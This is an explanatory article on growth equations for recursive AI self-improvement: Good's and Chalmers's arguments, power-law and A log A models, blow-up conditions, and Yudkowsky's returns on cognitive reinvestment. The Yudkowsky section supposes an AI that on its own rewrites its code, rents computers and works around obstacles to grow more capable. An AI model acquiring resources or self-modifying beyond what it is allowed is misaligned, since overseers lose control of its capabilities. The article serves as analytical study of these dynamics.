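# Growth equations for recursive self-improvement: explosion, steady growth or convergence to a ceiling

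## From a verbal argument to a growth equation

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps make a better AI system, which then helps make one that is better still. Because each system's ability contributes to making its successor, the speed of progress depends on the ability already reached. Growth equations express this dependence mathematically. Depending on the equation and the numbers in it, ability can reach infinity by a fixed date, grow at a steady percentage rate, grow without limit but at a falling percentage rate, or level off below some maximum.

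Writers disagree about how much the phrase "recursive self-improvement" should cover. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people apply it to any feedback from AI ability to AI progress, while others keep it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for progress that needs no humans. The broad usage is better for studying growth because it doesn't settle the outcome by definition. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) adopts it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and includes even cases where the gains quickly dwindle.

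### Good's argument and the missing number

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people could, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He expected the process to repeat, writing in his abstract that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines.

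In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined teaching a very intelligent machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He wrote that "explosive" progress in science would follow, meaning progress "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition compares progress with history and does not require it to become infinite.

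If the premises hold, the argument shows that each machine can build a better one, but Good did not say how much better. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence. Its successors might score 110, 121 and 133, each a tenth better than its designer, and the fiftieth successor would score almost 12,000. Or they might score 101, 102 and 103, and the fiftieth would score 150. Both sequences fit Good's argument. He also gave no figure for how long each machine would take to design the next. He thought it "odds on" that machines would not get stuck at a level where their work looks uninspired beside a gifted human's, though he allowed in a footnote that a brain with too many neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation.

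Later writers worked on the missing number. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph, under a heading about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write that the explosion "may not follow" if new ideas become harder to find or if the feedback runs into a bottleneck.

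### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made the missing step an explicit assumption, which he called the most crucial one in the argument. This assumption, the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Call the original designers AI₀ (they may be human) and the more intelligent system they build AI₁. Let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s, so that δ = 1.1 means AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than its makers. By the thesis, AI₁ can design systems at least δ times as intelligent as any that AI₀ could design. Since AI₀ could design AI₁, AI₁ can design an AI₂ at least δ times as intelligent as itself. AI₂ can do the same for AI₃, and after n generations the level is at least δⁿ times the starting one. With δ = 1.1, this lower bound passes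 100 times the starting level, Chalmers's illustrative threshold for superintelligence, in the 49th generation. He needs the thesis to hold only within some class of systems, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach that threshold.

Chalmers supports the thesis by observing that small differences in design ability among humans seem to make enormous differences to what gets designed. Turing helped to invent the computer, for example, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This comparison covers only a narrow band of ability within one species, so it is weak evidence of what the fortieth generation of machines could do for the forty-first. Chalmers concedes that greater intelligence might not bring greater design skill, that intelligence might have an upper limit, and that gains might shrink with each generation, say from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. He also notes that whether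 the argument succeeds can depend on the scale chosen for intelligence.

In a later reply to 26 commentaries, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers regretted that no commentator had focused on the thesis, and thought that the success of his argument might depend largely on it. He repeated a parody he had heard from a teacher at a talk in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher whom we train to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this to happen, and a teacher who is 10% better than a colleague need not produce pupils who teach 10% better than the colleague's. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone cannot establish the conclusion, which depends on the size of the gain passed on.

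Even if the thesis is true, exact proportionality gives slower growth than the word "explosion" suggests. If intelligence increases by a constant ratio each generation, and each generation takes the same time, it grows exponentially, like compound interest. Faster growth requires either a ratio that rises from one generation to the next or generations that get shorter. When Chalmers argues that superintelligence would come *soon*, he adds a separate premise about faster hardware.

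### Writing the feedback as an equation

Let A be capability, the quantity that improves. Depending on the author, it may be intelligence, the efficiency of algorithms, or research output. Its rate of change, dA/dt, is the amount A gains per unit of time. Its growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, is that gain as a fraction of A's present level. If A is 50 and rising by 5 a year, its growth rate is 10% a year.

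The doubling time is how long A takes to double. At a constant growth rate g, it is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69/g, so growth of 10% a year gives a doubling time of 6.9 years. Where progress comes in separate generations, Ord divides the length of a generation by the number of doublings in it. A one-year generation that adds 10% achieves about 0.14 of a doubling, so the doubling time is 7.3 years. The two figures differ because growth compounds continuously in the first case and annually in the second. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant and super-exponential if it keeps shrinking.

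Feedback enters when the rate of change depends on the level already reached:

dA/dt = f(A)

The function f describes how much progress a given level of capability produces. Elasticity is the standard measure of how strongly progress responds to capability. It is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input, with other inputs fixed. Here the output is dA/dt and the input is A. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% increase in capability makes progress about 2% faster. The growth rate is progress divided by capability, so it rises by about 1%, and growth speeds up as capability increases. If the elasticity is 0.5, the growth rate falls by about 0.5% for each 1% increase in capability. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same, which is the smooth counterpart of exact proportionality between designer and design.

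The words "with other inputs fixed" matter because AI developers have kept adding chips, money and staff. A developer that doubles its computing power every year might progress exponentially with hardly any feedback. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady technical growth has required ever more research effort. Steady past growth is therefore poor evidence about the strength of the feedback loop.

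Modellers isolate the feedback by holding every input except AI capability (A) constant, a setup called the closed loop. If the growth rate of A still rises with its level, Cunningham and colleagues call the result a self-sustaining acceleration, which happens when the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A exceeds 1. They caution that the elasticity may change as A rises, so an acceleration at one moment does not guarantee acceleration later.

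### Four outcomes

The table gives one closed-loop example of each outcome, using illustrative numbers. Every row starts at A = 1 with a growth rate of 10% a year, and only the form of f differs.

| Outcome | dA/dt | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-time blow-up | 0.1A² | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.0 | no value: A passes every finite level before year 10 | no value |
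| Exponential growth | 0.1A | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 | 22,026 |
| Slow but unbounded growth | 0.1√A | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4.00 | 36.0 |
| Approach to a ceiling of 10 | (A/9)(1 − A/10) | 1.10 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 5.06 | just under 10 |

Early observations would do little to distinguish the four rows. After a year their values are within 1% of one another. After five years the blow-up is higher, but the other three are still within about 6% of each other, a smaller difference than anyone can measure in an AI system's capability.

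Slow growth and the approach to a ceiling lead to different levels of capability, although the growth rate falls towards zero in both. Cunningham and colleagues label all growth with an elasticity below 1 as "fizzling out", which is a fair description of the growth rate but can mislead badly about where capability ends up. In the slow row the yearly gain increases from 0.10 at the start to 0.60 in year 100, though not as fast as A does. In the ceiling row the yearly gain peaks around year 20 and then falls towards zero. The ceiling row is ahead for the first four decades. Slow growth overtakes it just after year 40, passes 10 about three years later, and in year 180 reaches 100, which the ceiling row never reaches.

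Slow growth and a low ceiling give opposite answers to whether machines will *ever* be a hundred times as capable as at the start, but the same answer to whether this will happen within a decade. Without the words "soon after", Chalmers's conclusion is consistent with slow growth, though a low enough ceiling would still refute it.

The two outcomes also need different evidence, because finding that progress is getting harder does not prove that it will stop. In the research-economics models, each improvement is harder to find than the one before, which can lower the growth rate indefinitely. But Ord observes that simple power-law diminishing returns of this kind cannot stop growth on their own. A ceiling requires f(A) to fall to zero at some finite level of A. In the table, the factor (1 − A/10) makes this happen, much as overcrowding does in models of animal populations.

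### Smooth curves and separate generations

An equation in dA/dt treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain in capability contributing immediately to the next. Real feedback happens in steps. Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. The howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel that distance. Steps that short are hard to hear, and a smooth equation describes the howl well. The steps in AI development can last months or years, because a better training method contributes nothing to research until someone has trained a model with it.

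The stepwise version is a difference equation:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Here n counts generations, and f(Aₙ) is the increment, the gain from one generation to the next. The equation does not include time, so a forecast also requires the generation time, which is how long each trip round the loop takes.

The choice between the two versions hardly matters for modest growth, but it matters a great deal for a blow-up. Take the blow-up rule from the table and apply it once a year, so that each year A gains a tenth of its square. In year 10, when the smooth version has already gone to infinity, A is 6.1. By year 15 it is above 16,000. It is still finite then and in every later year, because a finite number of steps, each adding a finite amount, cannot add up to infinity. A fixed generation time therefore replaces the blow-up with growth that is faster than exponential.

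### What an infinity in a model means

Mathematicians use "singularity" for the date at which a modelled quantity becomes infinite. Futurists have used it much more loosely, and Chalmers applies it to Good's process of machines designing better machines, whether or not anything in that process becomes infinite. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in finite time, which is a far stricter condition than Good set.

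None of these authors predicts a physical infinity. Good predicted only unprecedented speed. Chalmers writes that relativity and quantum mechanics, or simply a finite supply of energy, rule out repeating the process without limit. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes capability would literally become infinite. He suggests reading a singularity as physicists often do, as a sign that the model must break down before that point and that some factor it leaves out must take over.

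A model that breaks down in this way can still be useful. In the blow-up row of the table, A reaches 10 after 9 years, 100 after 9.9 and 1,000 after 9.99. If a real system followed that curve until it hit a hard limit at 1,000, the equation would have correctly described a thousandfold rise and failed only in the last four days before the date when it predicts infinite A.

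## The power-law equation and its three regimes

Three of the four rows in the table of outcomes come from a single equation with different exponents:

dA/dt = kA^p

The returns exponent p is the elasticity of progress with respect to capability. It was 2 in the blow-up row, 1 in the exponential row and 0.5 in the slow row. The constant k is the growth rate when A = 1.

Economists like this form because a single exponent covers both weak and strong feedback. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply it to an AI that works on improving itself, where A is the AI's intelligence across all cognitive tasks. They write the exponent as 1 + φ, so φ = p − 1.

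### Solving the equation

The first step is to put everything involving A on one side and time on the other:

dA / A^p = k dt

A small gain dA therefore takes a time of dA/(kA^p). Adding up these small times from the starting level A₀ to some later level A, which is what integration does, gives for any p except 1:

(A^(1−p) − A₀^(1−p)) / (1 − p) = kt

Rearranging for A gives the level at time t:

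A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

When p = 1, the same addition gives ln(A/A₀) = kt, so A = A₀e^(kt), which is ordinary exponential growth.

The sign of 1 − p decides the rest. If p is below 1, the quantity in square brackets increases steadily and the power outside is positive, so A keeps rising for as long as time runs. If p is above 1, the bracket shrinks steadily and the power outside is negative, so A is 1 divided by a power of something that is heading for zero. A becomes infinite when the bracket gets there, which happens at

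t* = A₀^(1−p) / ((p − 1)k)

Suppose A₀ = 1 and k = 0.7 a year, so that growth begins at 70% a year whatever the exponent. With p = 0.8, the solution is A = (1 + 0.14t)⁵. With p = 1.2, it is A = 1/(1 − 0.14t)⁵, which becomes infinite at t* = 1/0.14, or about 7.1 years.

| Exponent | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8 | 1.93 | 3.44 | 14.2 | 30.4 | 79.6 |
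| p = 1 | 2.01 | 4.06 | 33.1 | 134 | 1,097 |
| p = 1.2 | 2.13 | 5.17 | 412 | 312,500,000 | no value |

After one year the highest figure is only 10% above the lowest. After five years it is 29 times the lowest.

The difference comes from how the doubling time changes as A grows. By the formula above, going from A to 2A takes a time proportional to A^(1−p), so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. With p = 0.8 the factor is 1.15, and the doubling time rises from 1.06 years for the first doubling to 3.7 years for the tenth and almost 15 years for the twentieth. With p = 1 every doubling takes 0.99 years. With p = 1.2 the factor is 0.87, and the doubling time falls from 0.92 years for the first doubling to 97 days for the tenth and 24 days for the twentieth. In this last case the doubling times form a geometric series, 0.92 + 0.80 + 0.70 and so on, that adds up to 7.14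 years. Infinitely many doublings fit into that period, which is why A has no finite value at the end of it.

### When the blow-up comes

The blow-up date is very sensitive to how far p exceeds 1. In the example, t* is 1.4 years for p = 2, 14 years for p = 1.1 and 143 years for p = 1.01. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that he had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough for a singularity. He then wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found that, with A₀ and k both 1, the blow-up comes at t = n. The date recedes as n grows and the exponent approaches 1, but any exponent above 1 still produces a blow-up.

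A higher starting value of A also makes the blow-up come sooner. With p = 1.2, a system that starts at A = 32 blows up in half the time it would take from A = 1.

Real progress would not follow the formula exactly, but bounds on its rate are enough to prove or rule out a blow-up in finite time. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that if capability always improves at least as fast as kA^p, with p above 1, it blows up no later than t*. They also prove that if, for large A, the rate of improvement never exceeds a fixed multiple of A, capability cannot blow up in finite time. The first result requires its inequality to hold at every capability level from the starting one upwards. Nobody can check that in advance, and physical limits make it false at some level.

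### Why an exponent below 1 sets no ceiling

When p is below 1, the growth rate is kA^(p−1), which falls as A rises. In the example with p = 0.8, it drops from 70% a year at the start to 29% after ten years and under 5% after a hundred. But A is about 760,000 by then, and it passes a million in year 107 and a billion in year 444. Starting from A₀ = 1, A reaches any target M, however large, in a finite time of (M^(1−p) − 1)/((1 − p)k).

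A still grows without limit when p is negative, even though each improvement makes the next one slower in absolute terms as well as in percentage terms. With p = −1 and the same k, A = √(1 + 1.4t). It takes 71 years to reach 10 and more than 7,000 years to reach 100, so on a human timescale the system has stalled. The yearly gains shrink towards zero, but their sum eventually exceeds any fixed total.

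A ceiling therefore has to be a separate assumption in the model. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model a feedback loop that runs through AI software, with separate parameters for the distance to the effective limits of software and the returns to software research.

A common argument for a low exponent is that ideas get harder to find. Aghion and colleagues think the evidence fits low values of φ on average, and they discuss two causes. One is the burden of knowledge, meaning that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. A machine might escape this by absorbing far more than any person can. The other is fishing out, meaning that people find the easy ideas first. They expect machines to bring no relief from this, because a better fisherman does not change "what is in the pond". Fishing out could therefore keep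 p below 1 even if machines did all the research.

### The blow-up condition

Nothing guarantees that progress follows the same power of A at every level. Ord asks which of these results hold for the general equation dA/dt = f(A). The method is the same as before. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

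If this integral is finite, its value is the time at which A blows up to infinity. Otherwise, A stays finite at all times. Ord calls a finite integral the blow-up condition and adds that f(A) must be positive at every level from A₀ upwards. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral is finite only when p > 1, which agrees with the solution above.

With power laws, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a blow-up. Other functions break this link, and Ord's main example is

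dA/dt = A log A

Suppose dA/dt = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, although extremely slowly, so A does not become infinite in finite time. Let u = log A. The rate of change of u equals the growth rate of A, so du/dt = u. This means u grows exponentially and A grows doubly exponentially. Each squaring of A takes the same time, so going from 10 to 100 takes as long as going from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million.

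Aghion and colleagues call acceleration a Type I growth explosion if growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment, and a Type II explosion if output becomes infinite in finite time. They note that writers who give a date for "the singularity" differ over which type they mean.

Type I growth never reaches infinity in finite time, but it can be faster than a power law that does over any range that matters. Under dA/dt = A log A, a system that starts at A = 1 stays there because log 1 is zero, so Moravec used A(1 + log A). With k = 0.7, this starts from 1 with the same 70% growth rate as the earlier examples, and its solution is the double exponential A = exp(e^(0.7t) − 1). After two years A is 21, against 5 for the power law with p = 1.2. After five years it is about 90 trillion, against 412. The power law goes to infinity at 7.14 years, but it overtakes the double exponential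 less than a ten-thousandth of a second before then. By that point both have passed 10⁶³, which is too large for either curve to describe anything real.

The same function shows why an elasticity above 1 does not guarantee a blow-up. The elasticity of A(1 + log A) is 2 when A = 1, about 1.13 when A = 1,000 and about 1.07 when A is a million. It always exceeds 1 but approaches 1 as A grows. Jafari and colleagues show that a blow-up follows if the elasticity stays above 1 by some fixed margin at all sufficiently high values of A.

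Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up unless we already know the form of f. The integral covers every range, so faster growth in one can offset slower growth in another. An elasticity above 1 is therefore only limited evidence for a blow-up. In Ord's example, a capability measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. A reader of the power-law models might still mistake it for hyperbolic growth, which ends in a blow-up.

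### Kurzweil's case for A log A

The futurist Ray Kurzweil argued for a logarithmic term in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). His variable W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He starts from the assumption that new knowledge arrives in proportion to existing knowledge, which gives exponential growth, and observes that any power of W above 1 would produce a singularity instead. He finds that hard to believe, since matter and energy are apparently finite and infinite knowledge would have to come from them. He therefore proposes

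dW/dt = W + W log W

which is the equation that Moravec solved.

Kurzweil takes the extra term from the value of networks. If a network has n users, he argues, its value to each of them grows as log n, so its total value grows as n log n. Bob Metcalfe had proposed that total value grows as n², but Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because doubling the size of the Internet would increase its value to him but not double it. He also points to the history of computing power, which by his figures doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year by the time he wrote. He describes this pattern as doubly exponential.

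Finite resources are a reason to expect a ceiling, but not to prefer A log A to A². A finite world can't sustain the double-exponential growth that A log A produces any more than it can reach the infinite value that A² predicts. With k = 0.7, a double exponential that starts from 1 passes 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in about seven and a half years.

The historical argument is weak for another reason. In his appendix, Kurzweil first derives double exponential growth without a logarithmic term, by assuming that the resources spent on computing grow exponentially for reasons outside the loop. The trend he reports would look the same with or without the logarithmic term, so it cannot show that a closed loop would follow W log W.

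The argument from networks is the most useful of the three because it describes a mechanism. In his version for AI research, Ord supposes that there are A AI researchers and that each one's contribution is proportional to log A, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Their combined progress is then proportional to A log A. Ord considers this plausible but fragile. If ideas get harder to find as A rises, or if researchers duplicate one another's work, the function can easily fall outside the narrow range that gives super-exponential growth without a blow-up. He thinks this range is much wider when the feedback comes in separate generations.

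### From logarithmic growth to a last-minute explosion

Ord tabulates many choices of f, ordered from the slowest growing to the fastest. A shortened version follows, with constants left out.

| f(A) | A grows roughly as | Blow-up? |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−A) | log t | No |
| 1/A | √t | No |
| constant | t | No |
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A(log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
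| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | Yes |

Even when f falls exponentially, as in the top row, A has no ceiling. The boundary for blow-up lies between A log A and A(log A)². Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, still without blow-up, but raising the log(log A) factor to any power above 1 causes blow-up. Moravec found the same pattern by adding one logarithm after another, and wondered what the limit of the process might be, a function "barely faster than linear" yet on the edge of a singularity.

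The solutions for the last three rows all reach infinity, but a faster-growing f concentrates more of the rise in the final moments. For example, f = A(1 + log A)² starting from A = 1 and f = e^A starting from A = 0 both blow up at t = 1. At t = 0.9 the first has reached about 8,100 and the second only 2.3. At t = 0.99 the first is near 10⁴³ and the second is still only 4.6, so an observer of the second system would see nothing remarkable until almost no time was left.

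### What a change of scale can and cannot alter

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so one modeller's A may be another's log A. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose improvement can correctly be called either roughly linear or exponential. It is roughly linear in Elo points, which researchers use to rate the programs. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying strength, and the programs' strength has grown exponentially. Strength is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other.

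Let B = log A. If dA/dt = kA, then dB/dt = k, so exponential growth in A is linear growth in B. Likewise, double-exponential growth in A is exponential growth in B. Whether growth counts as super-exponential therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

In a blow-up, by contrast, A passes every finite value before t*, and so does log A, because log A grows without bound whenever A does. Ord calls two measures similar when unbounded growth in either implies unbounded growth in the other. Similar measures therefore blow up on the same date or not at all.

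In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumes that each addition to world knowledge W multiplies computer speed V, so that V = e^W. When humans add knowledge at a steady pace, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. He then supposes that computers produce all the new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed. Then dW/dt = e^W and dV/dt = V². These equations are the last two rows of the table, and here they describe the same progress on two scales. When 99% of the time to the blow-up has passed, knowledge is 4.6 and speed is 100, and both become infinite at the same time.

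The exponent itself is less robust. If one researcher measures A and another measures A², an exponent of 1.2 for the first is 1.1 for the second, and 0.8 becomes 0.9. Squaring the measure never moves p across 1, but taking logarithms can hide the acceleration altogether. With p = 1.2 and k = 0.7, the equation for B = log A is dB/dt = 0.7e^(0.2B), whose elasticity is 0.2B. This stays below 1 until A reaches about 148, four and a half years into a process that blows up after seven, so an elasticity below 1 on the log scale does not rule out an explosion.

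Some pairs of measures are not similar in Ord's sense, because one can go to infinity while the other stays within fixed limits. Let A be a system's mean time between failures and B the percentage of tasks it gets right. A system that fails once in 10 tasks is 90% reliable, and one that fails once in 1,000 is 99.9% reliable. If A goes to infinity at t*, B reaches 100%, which may be hard to achieve but is not paradoxical. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. Physicists took decades to establish that the singularity at a black hole's event horizon in Schwarzschild's equations was of this kind, while the one at the centre was not.

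He thinks METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of how long a task an AI system can complete, behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would perform the kinds of task in METR's benchmark with perfect reliability at any length. It could still lack creativity or the ability to learn continually, and another system might solve harder problems with far less computing power.

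Aghion and colleagues describe a similar gap between intelligence and economic output. In their scenario, a superintelligence raises productivity to infinity in some tasks, but production also needs other tasks that it cannot radically improve. For instance, the laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient power stations can become. There is then a singularity in cognitive capability but not in output, and the economy may not even grow much afterwards.

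## Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment

The exponent p summarises a feedback loop in one number but doesn't describe the process behind it. Yudkowsky (2013) tried to describe that process in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An AI does cognitive work, such as writing programs and analysing experiments. It can invest some of that work in obtaining more hardware, designing faster hardware or finding better algorithms. Any of these lets it do more cognitive work, which it can invest in the same way. The extra cognitive work it gains is the return on cognitive reinvestment.

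Suppose an AI studies its own code for a week and finds a change that lets it do 1% more work, which counts as one unit of gain. With the extra work it finds a second change worth half a unit, and with the extra work from that change it finds a third worth a quarter. Each gain leads to a smaller one, and the process gradually stops. If the second change had been worth one and a half units and the third two and a quarter, each gain would have led to a larger one. Whether the gains shrink or grow depends on the multiplier, m, which is the size of each gain divided by the size of the gain before it.

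### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky illustrates the multiplier with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a rackets court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms or be lost. Here m is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to. (Physicists write it as k.)

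The pile consisted of uranium and graphite bricks. Each added layer of uranium raised m, because neutrons had more chances to hit an atom before escaping. Fermi had calculated that m would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57, so the team inserted rods covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium as it added layer 57. It then drew one rod out in steps of six inches. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod drawn out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. The count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

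The multiplier was 1.0006, so the neutron count took more than 1,100 generations to double. Doubling took two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, coming from the later breakdown of fission products. The prompt neutrons, which atoms emit as they split, had a multiplier of only 0.9946 and could not sustain the reaction alone. If the prompt multiplier had been 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The multiplier in a nuclear weapon is about 2.3.

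Fermi knew that the last reading would not level off as the earlier ones had, because he understood neutrons and uranium. Extrapolating from the earlier readings would have given the wrong answer. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody understands cognitive algorithms nearly as well, so he hopes only to learn whether m is below 1, near 1 or far above it. He adds that he is not arguing by analogy. An AI that wanted to improve would look for ways around an obstacle, for instance, whereas uranium bricks don't try to push a cadmium rod back out.

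### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky calls the result an "intelligence fizzle" if m is below 1. The argument for a fizzle is that most search problems are exponentially large, so each equal step in performance multiplies the computing power needed by the same factor. An AI that invests w units of work would then get back log(w), and reinvesting that would give log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the return rises from 6.908 to 6.915, and a third round leaves it at 6.915 to three decimal places.

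A multiplier slightly above 1 gives an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting what people discover, and on this view AI would gradually raise the growth rate. Yudkowsky attributes this view, roughly, to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had debated the subject at length.

Yudkowsky thinks that m is far above 1 and that the returns come quickly, like prompt neutrons. An AI could rewrite its software or rent existing computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Even with such returns, growth need not become infinite in finite time. If each gain is 2.3 times the last and every round takes equally long, growth is very fast but only exponential.

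The comparison with neutrons is also imperfect because a neutron is gone once it has split an atom, whereas a better algorithm helps in every later round. Gains can therefore easily increase. In the slow but unbounded row of the table of outcomes, each yearly gain in A is larger than the last, so the multiplier m stays above 1 even though the growth rate keeps falling. Measured in doublings of A, the yearly gains of the same process shrink, so m is below 1. For a power law, m exceeds 1 in units of A whenever p is positive, but in doublings only when p exceeds 1. Yudkowsky never fixes a unit of intelligence, and without one, there is no definite answer to whether a gain leads to more than one further gain.

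### Evidence from chess and evolution

The paper lists a dozen observations that might be relevant to the return on cognitive reinvestment. They follow different curves, and Yudkowsky concludes that no single law covers them all.

Chess offers some support for a fizzle. Exponentially more computing power lets a fixed program search only linearly deeper, and its Elo rating rises about linearly. Yudkowsky contrasts this with progress in algorithms. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion operations a second. Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, about a fifth of the computing power. He infers that better software brings higher returns than better hardware. But human programmers wrote both programs, so the comparison includes no feedback from chess ability to chess programming. He responds by modeling progress in chess as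 a function of computing power and programmers' time, and treating the programmers' intelligence as a separate quantity that could change.

Yudkowsky relies most on evidence from human evolution. The early hominid *Australopithecus* appeared about 3.2 million years before *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.8 million years before modern humans. He argues that if each improvement to the brain had been much harder to evolve than the one before, the later interval should have been far longer.

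Yudkowsky's second argument is based on brain size. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses around 20% of the body's energy. When a better neural algorithm lets a smaller brain do the same work, a species that gains little from extra thinking should evolve a smaller brain. Hominid brains grew, so the benefits of extra thinking must have outweighed the drawbacks of a larger brain. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky warns that this is evidence of rising returns on brain size and does not measure how intelligence scales with it.

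One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become far stronger after *Homo erectus*. The shorter interval could then contain much more selection, with much lower returns on each unit. Yudkowsky replies with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading to the whole population, and needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of N. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 768 generations, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes nearly 7,700. So if the advantage from each mutation had become much smaller, brains would have almost stopped evolving.

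This reply sets a lower bound on the gains in fitness, but not on the gains in intelligence. If everyone prefers the cleverest mate, a tiny cognitive advantage can bring a large advantage in fitness. Yudkowsky concedes that he should lower his estimate to the extent that this happened.

A more damaging objection is that humans surpassed chimpanzees mainly by crossing a one-time threshold. Speech and writing let knowledge build up across millions of people, and an AI that already has access to this knowledge can't repeat the gain. Yudkowsky accepts that such thresholds exist but doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed all of them. Humans still can't, for example, copy a skill from one brain to another, add hardware to their brains or rewrite their own algorithms. He also admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains. The fossil record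 is good evidence that natural selection was not blocked on the way to the human brain, but it can't measure the returns beyond that point.

### Evidence from chips and science

To predict what AI would do, Yudkowsky takes a record of progress made by minds that stayed the same and asks what would happen if the progress also improved the minds. He calls this folding in. Suppose human engineers double computing speed every 18 months. Engineers who ran on the computers they designed would take 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't trust the figure, but he infers that progress would be much faster than the human trend.

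The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Yudkowsky put the question to Ray Kurzweil, who suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as intelligence rises, which would keep Moore's law on schedule. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect such a coincidence. Minds running a million times as fast as ours would experience as much time in 20.9 hours as passed between Socrates's birth and Turing's death, and he doubts that they would still need 18 months to develop their next chip.

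Yudkowsky has better evidence in the growth of Intel's research spending, which has been exponential but slower than the growth of computing power. For illustration, suppose that research effort had to double every 36 months to keep speed doubling every 18. Each doubling of speed would then need 1.41 times as much work as the last. If the engineers also became twice as fast with each doubling, the next would take only 71% as long. The doubling times of 18, 12.7, 9 months and so on add up to about 61 months, so rising difficulty at this rate would delay the blow-up but not prevent it.

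Slow factories and experiments are a more serious obstacle. Yudkowsky compares the wait for new equipment to delayed neutrons, and concedes that it might hold back an AI that thinks very fast. This is one reason he expects early growth to come from algorithms and existing hardware rather than new chips.

The history of human science is the hardest evidence for Yudkowsky to explain. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If discoveries are getting harder, AI researchers will face the same problem, as Aghion and colleagues argue. Yudkowsky mostly blames the apparent lack of acceleration on the way humans organise research. Every scientist needs years of training that nobody can copy, and bureaucracies waste good ideas.

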